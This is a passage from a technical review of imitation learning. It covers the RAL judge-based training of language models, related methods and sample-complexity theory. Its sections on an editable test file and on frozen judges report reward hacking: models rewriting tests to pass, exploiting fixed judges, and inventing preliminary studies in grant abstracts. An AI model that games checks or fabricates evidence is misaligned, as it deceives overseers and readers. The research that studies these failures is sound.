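*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tests a different kind of improvement. It simulates six demonstrators of unequal skill by mixing state-action pairs from a well-trained policy and a poorly trained one. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator each pair came from. If one demonstrator's data are 90% good and another's 10%, a pair that only the good policy produces appears nine times as often in the first set. The method uses such differences to estimate each demonstrator's skill and the probability that each pair is good. An expert labels five pairs to identify the good group. The learner's reward is −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that a pair is good.

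In the harder of two tests, about 10% of the pairs were good. On Ant, the data averaged a return of 1,816. GAIL, trained on all the data, reached 1,440, while the new method reached 5,932. Across four MuJoCo tasks and both tests, the new method beat the data's average in seven of eight cases.

The learner's score on Ant is well above the average demonstrator's, but probably not above the best one's. Since one pair in ten was good, the average and spread of the Ant data imply that the well-trained policy scored about 7,000. The same calculation gives that policy about 16,000 on HalfCheetah, where the learner reached 7,335. Identifying the good pairs raised the limit on the learner's score from the average of the data to the score of the best policy in it, and the learner stayed below the new limit.

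## Language models trained to pass for reference answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could compute the true return, even though the learner never received it. Many tasks people want language models to do have no such score. For example, an expert can recognise a good grant proposal, but no program can grade one reliably. Collections of good proposals do exist, though, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses collections of this kind as demonstrations. Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains one language model, the generator, to write answers that a second model, the judge, mistakes for reference answers.

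### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. The action fully determines the next state, which is the current state with the new token appended. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but each of RAL's demonstrations contains only a prompt and a reference answer.

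All of the generator's reasoning is therefore undemonstrated. The judge receives only the prompt x and the answer y, so reasoning earns reward only through the answer that follows it, much as steering back from the verge earned reward only once the car was on the road.

RAL's generators start from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that can already reason step by step, so training mainly changes which lines of reasoning are likely.

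### The judge's probability as the reward

The judge outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it assigns to A, D(x,y), is the generator's reward. A response in the wrong format earns 0, and the program leaves it out of the judge's training data so that stray reasoning cannot reveal which answers are generated. Like GAIL's reward −log(1 − D), D is never negative, but the generator receives it once per response instead of once per step, so writing more tokens does not in itself earn more reward.

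Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, show which objective this reward implies. Let ρ be the distribution of reference answers to a prompt and π the distribution of generated ones. The best possible judge outputs ρ/(ρ + π), so the generator's average reward is

Σ π × ρ/(ρ + π) = 1/2 − 1/4 × Σ (ρ − π)²/(ρ + π)

The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The average reward then reaches its maximum of 1/2. If the references are split 80–20 between two answers and the generator's answers are split 20–80, the average reward is 0.32.

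When a question has only one right answer and the references always give it, a perfect judge works as an exact checker. If the generator gives the right answer with probability p, D is 1/(1 + p) for that answer and 0 for every wrong one. The reward for the right answer falls from 0.91 at p = 0.1 to 0.5 at p = 1. A real judge can only approximate this, because it has to identify the right answer or at least detect signs of an error. When a question has several right answers, a perfect judge would also penalise right answers that the references never give.

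RAL trains the generator with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The program samples a group of 8 or 16 responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For a group of four with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely, including those in its reasoning. A useless reasoning step that precedes a good answer therefore becomes more likely too, and only the results of many groups can separate it from the useful steps.

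The generator also loses reward in proportion to its KL divergence from the model it started as. This penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

As with legged robots, a judge that can identify every generated answer gives them all nearly the same reward, so the program keeps the judge from improving too fast. It tracks a running average of the judge's accuracy on new batches and skips the judge's update when the average exceeds 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, depending on the task, it updates the judge anyway.

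### Three tasks with a hidden checker

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks whose answers a program can check, and used the checker only for evaluation. In the first task, the generator multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it combines three or four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and writes the expression into a small Python file. In the third, it converts a SMILES string, a text code for a molecule's structure, into a chemical formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and C2H6O as a formula.

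The table shows scores on held-out questions, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). "Exact reward" means training on the checker's verdict, and "product" means training on that verdict multiplied by the output of a judge the same size as the generator. Fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on the reference answers.

| Task | Generator | Exact reward | Product | Fine-tuning | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, larger judge |
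|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.005 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Chemical formulas | 8B | 0.679 | 0.776 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

(In Countdown-Code, a readable submission that fails the test still scores 0.2. If every submission was readable, a score of 0.878 means that the model solved about 85% of the problems.)

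With a large enough judge, RAL matched the exact reward on the first two tasks. Its small leads are within the margin of error, and it also trained for longer. In multiplication, the runs with 1.7B and 4B judges were slightly behind after 2,000 steps and caught up by 3,000. In Countdown-Code, the runs with smaller judges levelled off or got worse, while the run with the 14B judge came close to the exact reward and the one with the 32B judge overtook it by 4,000 steps. The 32B judge is about 19 times the size of the generator, so training takes a lot of compute, but the judge is only needed during training.

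Larger judges also gave more useful scores to wrong answers. In multiplication and Countdown-Code, their scores fell more consistently as the numerical error grew. An exact reward of 0 or 1 gives every wrong answer 0, so if every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

Bou and colleagues suggest that this explains why RAL beat the exact reward on chemical formulas, where the generator started with low accuracy. It can't be the whole explanation, because the product reward is also zero for every wrong answer, and training with it still reached 0.776, about the same as RAL with a judge of the same size.

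Fine-tuning did far better than RAL on chemical formulas and far worse on the other two tasks. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, because the references contain none. A model can apparently learn to write a formula directly, but a 0.6B model can't learn to write the product of two four-digit numbers that way. The comparison with fine-tuning therefore mostly measures how much each task benefits from reasoning.

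The judges were also given more information than the paper's title suggests. The multiplication judge's instructions describe the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code judge's instructions give the rules of the puzzle. Bou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the Countdown-Code references and kept only those that passed a programmed check. The experiments show that a judge can learn to apply a criterion stated in words, but they don't measure how well it would have found the criterion from examples alone.

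### An editable test file

A Countdown-Code response contains two files, the solution and the test that checks it, so a model could "pass" by rewriting the test. Bou and colleagues report little tampering but give no rate. This is weak evidence that RAL resists cheating, because RAL's reward doesn't depend on running the test and the generator gains nothing by changing it. The judge's input also includes whether the test file has changed. Every reference leaves it unchanged, so tampering would identify an answer as generated.

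Damani and colleagues tried a harder version, in which the reward came from running the submitted test. They first fine-tuned the generator on demonstrations, 10% of which had an altered test. Further training on the test result alone led to tampering in more than 96% of responses, at every KL penalty strength they tried. Their method, VARL, multiplies the test result by a discriminator's output, D. It reduced tampering to 1%, and accuracy on the real puzzle rose from 20% to 60%.

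With VARL, tampering increased around step 30 and then quickly fell. The formula for the best discriminator predicts this fall. If 90% of the generator's passing answers tamper with the test, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, D is 0.1 for tampering and 0.9 for an honest solution. If most demonstrations had included tampering, the same reward would have encouraged it. Matching the demonstrations exactly would have left the rate at 10%, but the generator ended up tampering less often than they did.

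### What three related methods need

Three methods from 2025 also train language models against a judge, but each needs different data. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, which learns from reference answers alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which also needs the expert's written reasoning. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which needs responses from a stronger model, the teacher.

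| Method | Data | What the judge evaluates | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Reference answers | A reference and a generated answer, side by side | 57.5% on DeepMath | 66.2% with exact rewards |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning and answers | The reasoning, at one or more tokens | 85.8% on GSM8K | 89.0% with exact rewards |
| GAD | A teacher's responses | The whole response | 52.1 from a GPT-4o grader | 51.7 for the teacher |

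(DeepMath is a collection of varied mathematics problems, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. The first two results are for 7B models and the third is for a 14B model.)

RARO's critic sees an expert's answer beside the generator's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Cai and colleagues introduced this comparison because a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess once the generator is good, which makes the reward noisy. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The generator earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The same model serves as both generator and critic, and it reasons before judging the answers.

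RARO provides better evidence than RAL that reasoning can develop without demonstrations of it, because it started from Qwen2.5 models that had no training in extended reasoning. On a version of Countdown where the target is always 24, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training on exact rewards. The model learned to try a combination, note that the result was too high or too low, and try another. RARO fell further behind exact rewards on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. In poetry, where a perfect imitation would be preferred to the human poem 50% of the time, a GPT-5 grader preferred the 7B model's poem 25% of the time, up from 1.2% before training.

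Removing any one component lowered RARO's accuracy. On DeepMath with a 1.5B model, accuracy was 41.3% for the full method, 36.9% without side-by-side comparison and 35.9% without the critic's reasoning. Removing the replay buffer, which keeps old answers in the critic's training data, lowered accuracy the most, to 35.4%. Without the buffer, the generator cycled through a set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic no longer detected it, until the critic rated every comparison a tie.

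R-AIRL uses AIRL's formula log D − log(1 − D), but D is an ordinary classifier instead of one that contains the policy. Its good examples include generated responses whose final answers agree with the expert's, and its bad examples include expert reasoning with deliberate errors added. Many checkers for school arithmetic also compare a final answer with a reference, so R-AIRL gets much of the same information as they do, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as learning without an external verifier.

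R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when it used the best of three settings for how often the critic scores the reasoning. Exact rewards did better still in all nine. Scoring only the end of a response was usually the most stable choice. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, scoring every token reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 38.4%. Token-level scores can also help locate errors. When the researchers planted one error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward fell within seven tokens of it in 55–81% of cases, depending on the model.

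GAD first warms up the student by fine-tuning it on the teacher's responses, and warms up the discriminator at the same time. It then trains the student to earn a high score from the discriminator, which learns to score the teacher's response above the student's. Skipping either warm-up made the results worse.

The 14B student's score is less impressive given that the same model scored 50.0 before training, only 1.7 points below the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Its responses also grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, compared with the teacher's 329, and a grader may reward the extra detail. However, in almost all comparisons with the original and fine-tuned models, human evaluators preferred GAD's responses more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

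GAD's results on judge size also differ from RAL's. A 3B student scored 48.9 with a 3B discriminator and 47.8 with a 7B one, and a 7B student gained nothing from a 14B discriminator. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two models should be evenly matched. RAL may have benefited from much larger judges because of its gate. Or a larger judge may help more when there is an answer to check, as in arithmetic, than in chat, where the student mainly has to learn the teacher's style.

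### Does the judge reward style or correctness?

Length, layout and word choice in text are like the irrelevant details that mislead discriminators in camera images. A generator trained on the judge's scores might learn to use these features to score higher without answering correctly more often.

Bou and colleagues reply that a surface feature stops being informative once generated answers share it with reference answers. Suppose that 90% of reference answers and 10% of generated ones begin with a heading. For a judge that uses this feature, a heading adds log 9, or 2.2, to log(D/(1 − D)). Once 90% of generated answers also begin with a heading, it adds nothing, and the judge has to rely on some other difference. Training would then act as a curriculum, moving from superficial features to deeper ones.

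This argument does not guarantee that the judge will ever learn to check correctness. For 1,234 × 5,678, a judge that could check only a product's length and last digit would give the correct answer, 7,006,652, the same score as 7,106,652, however long training continued. Features can also become informative again, as RARO's cycling generator shows.

The strongest evidence for the worry comes from Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing task. Human programmers usually fix a bug with a small edit. A model trained on the discriminator's score alone also learned to make small edits but did not fix more bugs. The researchers point out that the discriminator would have acted as a checker if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations. When they multiplied its score by the test result, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The discriminator alone hardly improved accuracy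 on their version of Countdown-Code either.

Fanconi and colleagues tested the worry. When their critic learned only to separate expert from generated reasoning, a 3B model reached 31% on GSM8K. Grouping responses by whether their final answers agreed with the expert's raised this to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the training data also included corrupted expert reasoning. With those corruptions, the correlation between reward and correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

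RAL's judge had an easier task on Countdown-Code than Damani and colleagues' discriminator, so RAL's success there may not contradict these results. The judge received only the expression and a note about the test file, while the discriminator received both files in full. The judge's instructions also included the rules, and the best results came from a judge much larger than the generator. Bou and colleagues say that such short answers leave little room for style. Their experiments support the claim that a capable judge can reward correctness once most stylistic differences are gone, but hardly test what happens when style and correctness conflict.

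Style can vary much more in longer texts. When Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generated stories varied widely in length during training. Training became steadier when they replaced each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone. A person had to decide what the discriminator should compare, as with the opening frames in the robot-camera experiments.

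### When no program can check the answer

Bou and colleagues also applied RAL to scientific abstracts, for which they had no checker. In one test, the prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while all 5,000 references were biomedical. The generator learned to write almost exclusively about biomedical topics. Its abstracts became less varied at first, but their diversity later returned to roughly its original level.

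A judge whose weights stayed fixed during training did much worse. The researchers rewarded a generator whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its abstract over a real one. Haiku's instructions named the field, and the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which the researchers did not count as biomedical. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues froze GAD's discriminator, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Continuing to train the judge evidently matters, although the Haiku comparison also changed the model and the form of the reward.

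The largest test used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32B generator wrote an abstract from a proposal's title, and a 235B judge trained on about 20,000 real abstracts. The judge also trained on old generated abstracts, to discourage cycling. Five language models and a group of people who had, or were studying for, a biomedical PhD were then given a title with one real and one generated abstract, and had to identify the generated one. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices, which would be 50 with guessing.

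| Writer of the abstract | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35 | 55 |
| Same generator before RAL | 4 or less | 44 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 21 |

The language models' judgments are clear evidence that RAL made the abstracts more like real ones. The human judgments are weaker evidence, because people were already close to guessing before the training. RAL's 55% has a margin of error of nine points, so the gain over 44% could be due to chance. The three commercial models received only a prompt, so their low scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with the style of NIH abstracts.

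None of these figures measures whether an abstract is true or describes a good experiment. Bou and colleagues print two abstracts that deceived all five language models and most of the human evaluators. One proposes treating acute kidney injury with particles and cites preliminary studies in which they worked better in mice than bardoxolone methyl, the most advanced drug candidate. The generator had only the title, so it invented the studies. The real abstract describes different particles, made of tellurium and caffeic acid, and reports an experiment its author carried out.

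RAL's reward favours such inventions. Real proposals often cite preliminary results, so an abstract that includes some resembles them more closely, and the judge has no laboratory records to check them against. Bou and colleagues list hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings" among the signs of more coherent argument in the later abstracts. A similar problem affects the reasoning. On inspection, it became more specific and matched the finished abstracts better, but the judge never receives it, so sound reasoning earns no more reward than unsound reasoning that leads to an equally convincing abstract.

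Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the generator and the judge. The judge could then penalise an abstract that contradicts those results. It still couldn't learn from the reference abstracts which proposed experiments will succeed, because the applicants wrote them before doing the work.

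## Bounds on lost return and the case for behaviour cloning

No program can compute the true return of a grant proposal, so nobody can measure the imitation gap of a model that writes one. Theorists can still prove a bound on the gap that holds for every reward in a set of possible rewards. Such bounds also indicate how many demonstrations a method needs, and by these bounds behaviour cloning needs far fewer than its reputation suggests.

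### The worst case over a set of rewards

Call the set of possible rewards R, the reward class. Theoretical versions of adversarial imitation look for the policy π that minimises

max over r in R of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ]

where J is again the expected return and π_E the expert's policy. The bracket is the imitation gap if r happens to be the true reward. If the largest gap over the class is 0.05 and the class contains the true reward, then the true gap is at most 0.05. The learner doesn't have to find out which reward is the true one. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, assume that the class contains it, which is common in this literature.

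The guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the class. In the example of the car that slides onto the verge, suppose the rewards in the class depend only on whether the car is on the road or the verge. The expert steers back, which works 80% of the time. Suppose the learner instead cuts across the pavement 80% of the time and otherwise keeps straight. It returns to the road as often as the expert, so its gap is zero under every reward in the class. With γ = 0.9, a drive that starts on the road includes about 0.99 discounted steps on the verge, and the learner crosses the pavement on 80% of them. If the true reward also subtracts 10 for each crossing, the learner's true gap is 0.99 × 0.8 × 10, or about 7.9. More demonstrations can't expose the problem, because no reward in the class depends on how the car gets back.

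The bound still holds approximately if the class contains a reward close to the true one. If that reward differs from the true one by at most δ at every step, then over an episode of H steps, swapping one for the other changes the expert's return and the learner's return by at most δH each. The true gap therefore exceeds the worst-case gap by at most 2δH, which is 2 for δ = 0.01 and H = 100.

### What a larger class costs

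A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but the learner then needs more demonstrations. Suppose every return lies between 0 and 1. For one reward, the average over N demonstrations misses the expert's expected return by more than ε with a probability of at most 2exp(−2Nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance of a miss on any reward in a finite class is at most |R| times that, where |R| is the number of rewards. Keeping this chance below 5% takes

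N = log(40|R|) / (2ε²)

demonstrations. With a thousand rewards and ε = 0.1, that is 530. A million rewards take 875, so a much larger class costs only a little more. Precision is expensive, however: reducing ε to 0.01 raises the 530 to about 53,000.

The learner then picks the policy with the smallest worst-case gap from the expert's estimated averages. The expert's own policy has a gap of at most ε from these estimates, so the chosen policy's gap is also at most ε. Its true gap from the expert is therefore at most 2ε under every reward in the class.

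At the other extreme, when the class contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations. Li and colleagues point out that the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Optimism about unknown surroundings

This calculation assumes that the learner can compute the return of any policy, which requires knowing what every action does. In an unfamiliar environment, the learner has to find this out by trying actions.

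Suppose a robot has learned that taking a corridor gives a return of 0.6, but it has never opened the door beside the corridor. Models of the building that fit its data predict returns between 0.1 and 0.9 for going through the door, averaging 0.5. A robot that relies on the average will always take the corridor. An optimistic robot uses the highest prediction and opens the door. If the return is 0.9, the robot has found a better policy. If it is 0.1, the new data contradict the models that predicted 0.9, and the robot goes back to the corridor.

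Li and colleagues build this principle into model-based adversarial imitation learning (MB-AIL). In each round, the program updates the reward to separate the expert from the learner's past policies. It then keeps every transition model whose log-likelihood on the collected data is within β of the best model's. From these models and all available policies, it picks the pair with the highest predicted return, runs that policy for one episode and adds the episode to its data. For example, if β is 5 and the door always leads to a dead end, then after eight attempts the program drops a model that gives the dead end a probability of 0.5, because that model's log-likelihood is 8 × log 2 ≈ 5.5 below the best model's.

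Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present OPT-AIL in *Provably and practically efficient adversarial imitation learning with general function approximation*. The method applies optimism directly to the Q values and needs no transition model. Its guarantee covers general function classes, whereas most earlier theory covered only small tables and linear formulas.

Optimism is the wrong principle if the learner cannot practise. An optimistic learner limited to a fixed set of recordings would choose untested actions and never get the data to correct its mistakes. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses optimism when the learner can act in the environment and pessimism when it cannot. For the optimistic version, the bound on average error per episode has one part that shrinks as 1/√K over K episodes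 and another that shrinks as 1/√N with N expert demonstrations. More practice reduces only the first part, which comes from not knowing the environment.

### A faster rate for a regularised objective

Error that shrinks as 1/√N is slow, since a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a faster rate, but for a different objective:

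L(π, r) = J_τ(π_E, r) − J_τ(π, r) − (α/2) × [ ω S_E(r²) + (1 − ω) S_π(r²) ]

The policy π tries to make L small and the reward r, which lies between −1 and 1, tries to make it large. L contains two regularisers:

- J_τ is the return minus τ times the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, added up over the episode. The reference can be a cloned policy. If it is uniformly random, the KL term amounts to an entropy bonus like GAIL's.
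- S_E(r²) and S_π(r²) are the expected totals of the squared reward over an expert episode and a learner episode. The penalty discourages large rewards, and ω, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two.

The algorithm alternates between planning and adjusting the reward. To plan, it estimates Q values from all past episodes, working backwards from the last step. It adds an exploration bonus where value functions that fit the data still differ, much as in the theory behind double exploration in the Atari work. It then gets the new policy by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with Q/τ. After running this policy for one episode, it moves the reward a limited distance towards one that better separates the expert from the learner. The final learner picks one of its K past policies at random at the start of each episode.

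The speed comes from the curvature that the regularisers add. Suppose the expert visits some state-action pair 0.1 more times per episode on average than the learner, and the penalty for giving that pair a reward of r is r²/4. The best r maximises 0.1r − r²/4, which reaches 0.01 at r = 0.2. If a small sample puts the difference at 0.12, the program chooses r = 0.24, which gives 0.0096 under the true difference, a loss of 0.0004. An estimate of 0.14 gives a loss of 0.0016. Doubling the sampling error quadruples the loss, and since sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, the loss shrinks as 1/N.

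Without the penalty, the best reward is always 1 or −1, and a small error near zero can flip it from one to the other. The loss is then proportional to the error itself. Like the penalty, the KL term prevents abrupt changes, so a small error in a Q value shifts the policy's action probabilities slightly instead of replacing one action with another.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regularised gap is at most of the order of

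1/K + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. The regularised gap is how far L still is from the balance point where neither side can improve. With 1,000 episodes and 100 demonstrations the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01, so more practice would barely help. The bound holds even for experts who act randomly. Its constants can be very large, though. One part of the practice requirement grows with the fifth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 32.

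The result does *not* say that the plain imitation gap shrinks this fast. The definitions imply that if the regularised gap is at most ε, the plain gap under any reward in the class is at most

ε + αH/2 + τD

where D is the expert's total KL divergence from the reference policy over an episode. For H = 100 and α = 1, the middle term is 50, and no amount of data reduces it. (The largest possible gap is 200.) The designer can reduce α and τ in proportion to ε, but the required demonstrations grow with 1/(αε) and the practice with 1/(τε). Both requirements then grow as 1/ε² again, and the advantage is gone. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that their rates do not carry over to the plain gap.

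### The bounds side by side

The table compares this result with four others. MB-TAIL comes from *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Log-loss cloning is behaviour cloning that maximises the probability of the recorded actions, as ordinary language-model training does. The middle columns convert the demonstration rates into numbers, ignoring constants. At an error of 0.1, 1/ε gives 10 demonstrations and 1/ε² gives 100.

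| Method | Main assumptions | Gap bounded | Demonstrations | At error 0.1 | At error 0.01 | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Policy class contains the expert, who never acts randomly | Plain | 1/ε | 10 | 100 | None |
| Log-loss cloning | Policy class contains the expert, who may act randomly | Plain | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| MB-TAIL | Finitely many states and actions; expert never acts randomly | Plain | 1/ε | 10 | 100 | 1/ε² |
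| OPT-AIL | Reward and value classes of limited complexity | Plain | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 | 1/ε² |
| MB-AIL | Classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the best policy | Plain | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 | 1/ε² |
| Dual regularisation | Value class can represent every planning step; α and τ stay fixed | Regularised | 1/ε | 10 | 100 | 1/ε |

The constants matter, as the 530 demonstrations in the earlier calculation show, and they differ between methods. MB-AIL's include the variance of the return, so it needs fewer demonstrations when the expert and the environment are nearly predictable. Still, no adversarial method in the table has a better demonstration rate for the plain gap than cloning, and all of them also need practice.

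### Cloning without compounding errors

The usual objection to cloning is that its errors compound, so that its gap can grow with the square of the episode's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this fear is often unfounded. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can represent, and let total rewards lie between 0 and B. If Π contains the expert and the expert never acts randomly, then with probability 1 − δ the gap of log-loss cloning after N demonstrations is at most

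8B × log(2|Π|/δ) / N

The bound does not depend on the length of the episode. With a thousand policies, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 850 demonstrations guarantee a gap below 0.1.

The older analysis starts from the rate of wrong actions per step. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step episodes, and each mistake might ruin the rest of its episode. But a policy that gets every step wrong in one episode out of a hundred also has a 1% error rate, and it loses at most 1% of the return. Foster and colleagues count the episodes in which the policy disagrees with the expert at least once, instead of counting wrong steps.

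With this way of counting, ten demonstrations are almost always enough to detect a policy that disagrees with the expert in 63% of episodes, since the chance that none of the ten contains a disagreement is about 1 in 20,000. Counting this way also removes the problem that the learner's mistakes take it to unfamiliar states. The learner and the expert take the same actions until their first disagreement, so the probability of ever disagreeing is the same whichever of them is in control. Low error on the expert's episodes therefore implies low error on the learner's.

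If each step can earn up to 1, then B equals the episode length H, and the bound grows in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can improve on this for every policy class. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and the limit holds even if the learner knows the transition probabilities and can ask the expert for advice during practice. For experts who act randomly, cloning's gap shrinks only as 1/√N, and no interactive method does better in every case.

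Experiments agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues cloned trained experts on the Walker2d walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, and varied the episode length while scaling rewards to keep the expert's return constant. The gap in return between the expert and the cloned policy did not grow with episode length, and on Beam Rider it shrank slightly. Results were less clear on a task where a network has to close nested brackets, because longer sequences also require a more complicated expert.

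This is a strong case for behaviour cloning, which needs no simulator, no practice that could damage a robot and no discriminator that might destabilise training. Anyone who recommends adversarial imitation should be able to say which assumption of the theorem fails in their task.

One such assumption is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as in most neural networks. The bound avoids dependence on length only if this holds. If the policy can follow a separate rule at each step, log|Π| grows with the length, and the quadratic growth returns. Xu and colleagues' proof that one trajectory can be enough concerns policies with separate rules, so it does not contradict Foster and colleagues.

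For such policies, knowing what actions do can make up for missing demonstrations. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) analyse a learner that copies the expert in recorded states and uses the known transition probabilities to correct its course elsewhere. MB-TAIL has to learn these probabilities by acting in the environment. According to Li and colleagues' comparison, when the total reward is at most 1, the number of demonstrations MB-TAIL needs grows with the square root of the episode's length, while the number cloning needs grows in proportion to the length. Ignoring constants, cloning would need 10 times as many demonstrations for 100-step episodes.

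### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. The assumption can fail when a robot learns from a person, who may see things the robot's camera misses or react in ways its network can't express. Researchers call this failure misspecification.

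Suppose even the best available policy picks a wrong action on a fraction ε₀ of the expert's steps. The bound for basic cloning, which minimises the number of wrong actions, then contains the term BHε₀. The bound therefore depends on the episode length H again, and no number of demonstrations removes the term. With B = 1, H = 1,000 and ε₀ = 0.001, the term equals 1, which is the whole return. Foster and colleagues show that basic cloning cannot avoid this dependence in the worst case. Log-loss cloning avoids it only if some available policy is close to the expert over entire episodes, which is a stricter condition.

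Practice can help here because some mistakes matter less than others. Suppose an expert steers 6 degrees to pass between a post and a wall, but the learner can only steer by multiples of 10. Cloning picks 10 degrees as the closest match and hits the wall. A learner trained on later reward finds that steering 10 degrees ends in a crash, while driving straight passes the post on the other side and leads back to the expert's route.

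Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which DAgger has a related advantage over cloning. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but its second action, which can repair a bad first one, is easy to learn. A cloning method has to learn the complicated rule, which can take an arbitrarily large number of demonstrations. DAgger learns only the repair, which takes a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and it relies on asking the expert what to do after a bad first action. An adversarial learner can't ask, so it benefits only if the demonstrations let it recognise a good repair.

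### When rewards are simpler than policies

Interaction may also help when the reward is simpler than the policy. Suppose an expert walks to a fixed goal in a maze of 100 squares. A cloning program that treats each square separately has to learn which of four directions to take from each one, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, with a natural logarithm of 139. A reward that marks the goal has only 100 possibilities, with a natural logarithm of 4.6. The number of demonstrations needed grows with these logarithms, so learning the reward should take about a thirtieth of the data.

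The learner still has to use the reward to work out which way to go. To do this it must know where the walls are, which it learns through practice. A cloning program with a complete map could list the best route to each of the 100 goals and choose among those 100 policies.

Li and colleagues find the same trade-off in their bounds. When the expert acts randomly, cloning needs demonstrations in proportion to log|Π|/ε² and MB-AIL in proportion to log|R|/ε². When the expert is predictable and only the environment is random, cloning's requirement falls to log|Π|/ε, while MB-AIL's stays at log|R|/ε². For example, if the maze has slippery floors, the recorded directions are the same every time, but the expert's returns vary with the slips, so MB-AIL needs many recordings to estimate their average. Ignoring constants and variance, an error of 0.1 takes 1,390 demonstrations for cloning and 460 for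 MB-AIL, while an error of 0.01 takes 13,900 and 46,000. A simple reward therefore gives MB-AIL an advantage at moderate precision, but cloning needs fewer demonstrations when the target error is below about 0.03.

In Li and colleagues' own experiments, the adversarial methods did better than cloning. On Humanoid, where the expert scored 5,885, cloning averaged 343, GAIL 1,614, OPT-AIL 2,014 and MB-AIL 5,816. On Hopper, where the expert scored 3,609, cloning reached 2,857 and MB-AIL 3,451. Each figure comes from three training runs. Some caution seems warranted because cloning equalled GAIL in earlier comparisons.

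In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied the question in language models, with comparisons instead of demonstrations. People had judged pairs of summaries, and a model can learn from such judgments in two ways. The direct way adjusts the model to make the preferred summaries more likely. The indirect way trains a reward model on the judgments, then trains the language model on its own summaries, scored by the reward model. Sampling these summaries adds no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that both ways give the same result if the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model and training finds the optimum.

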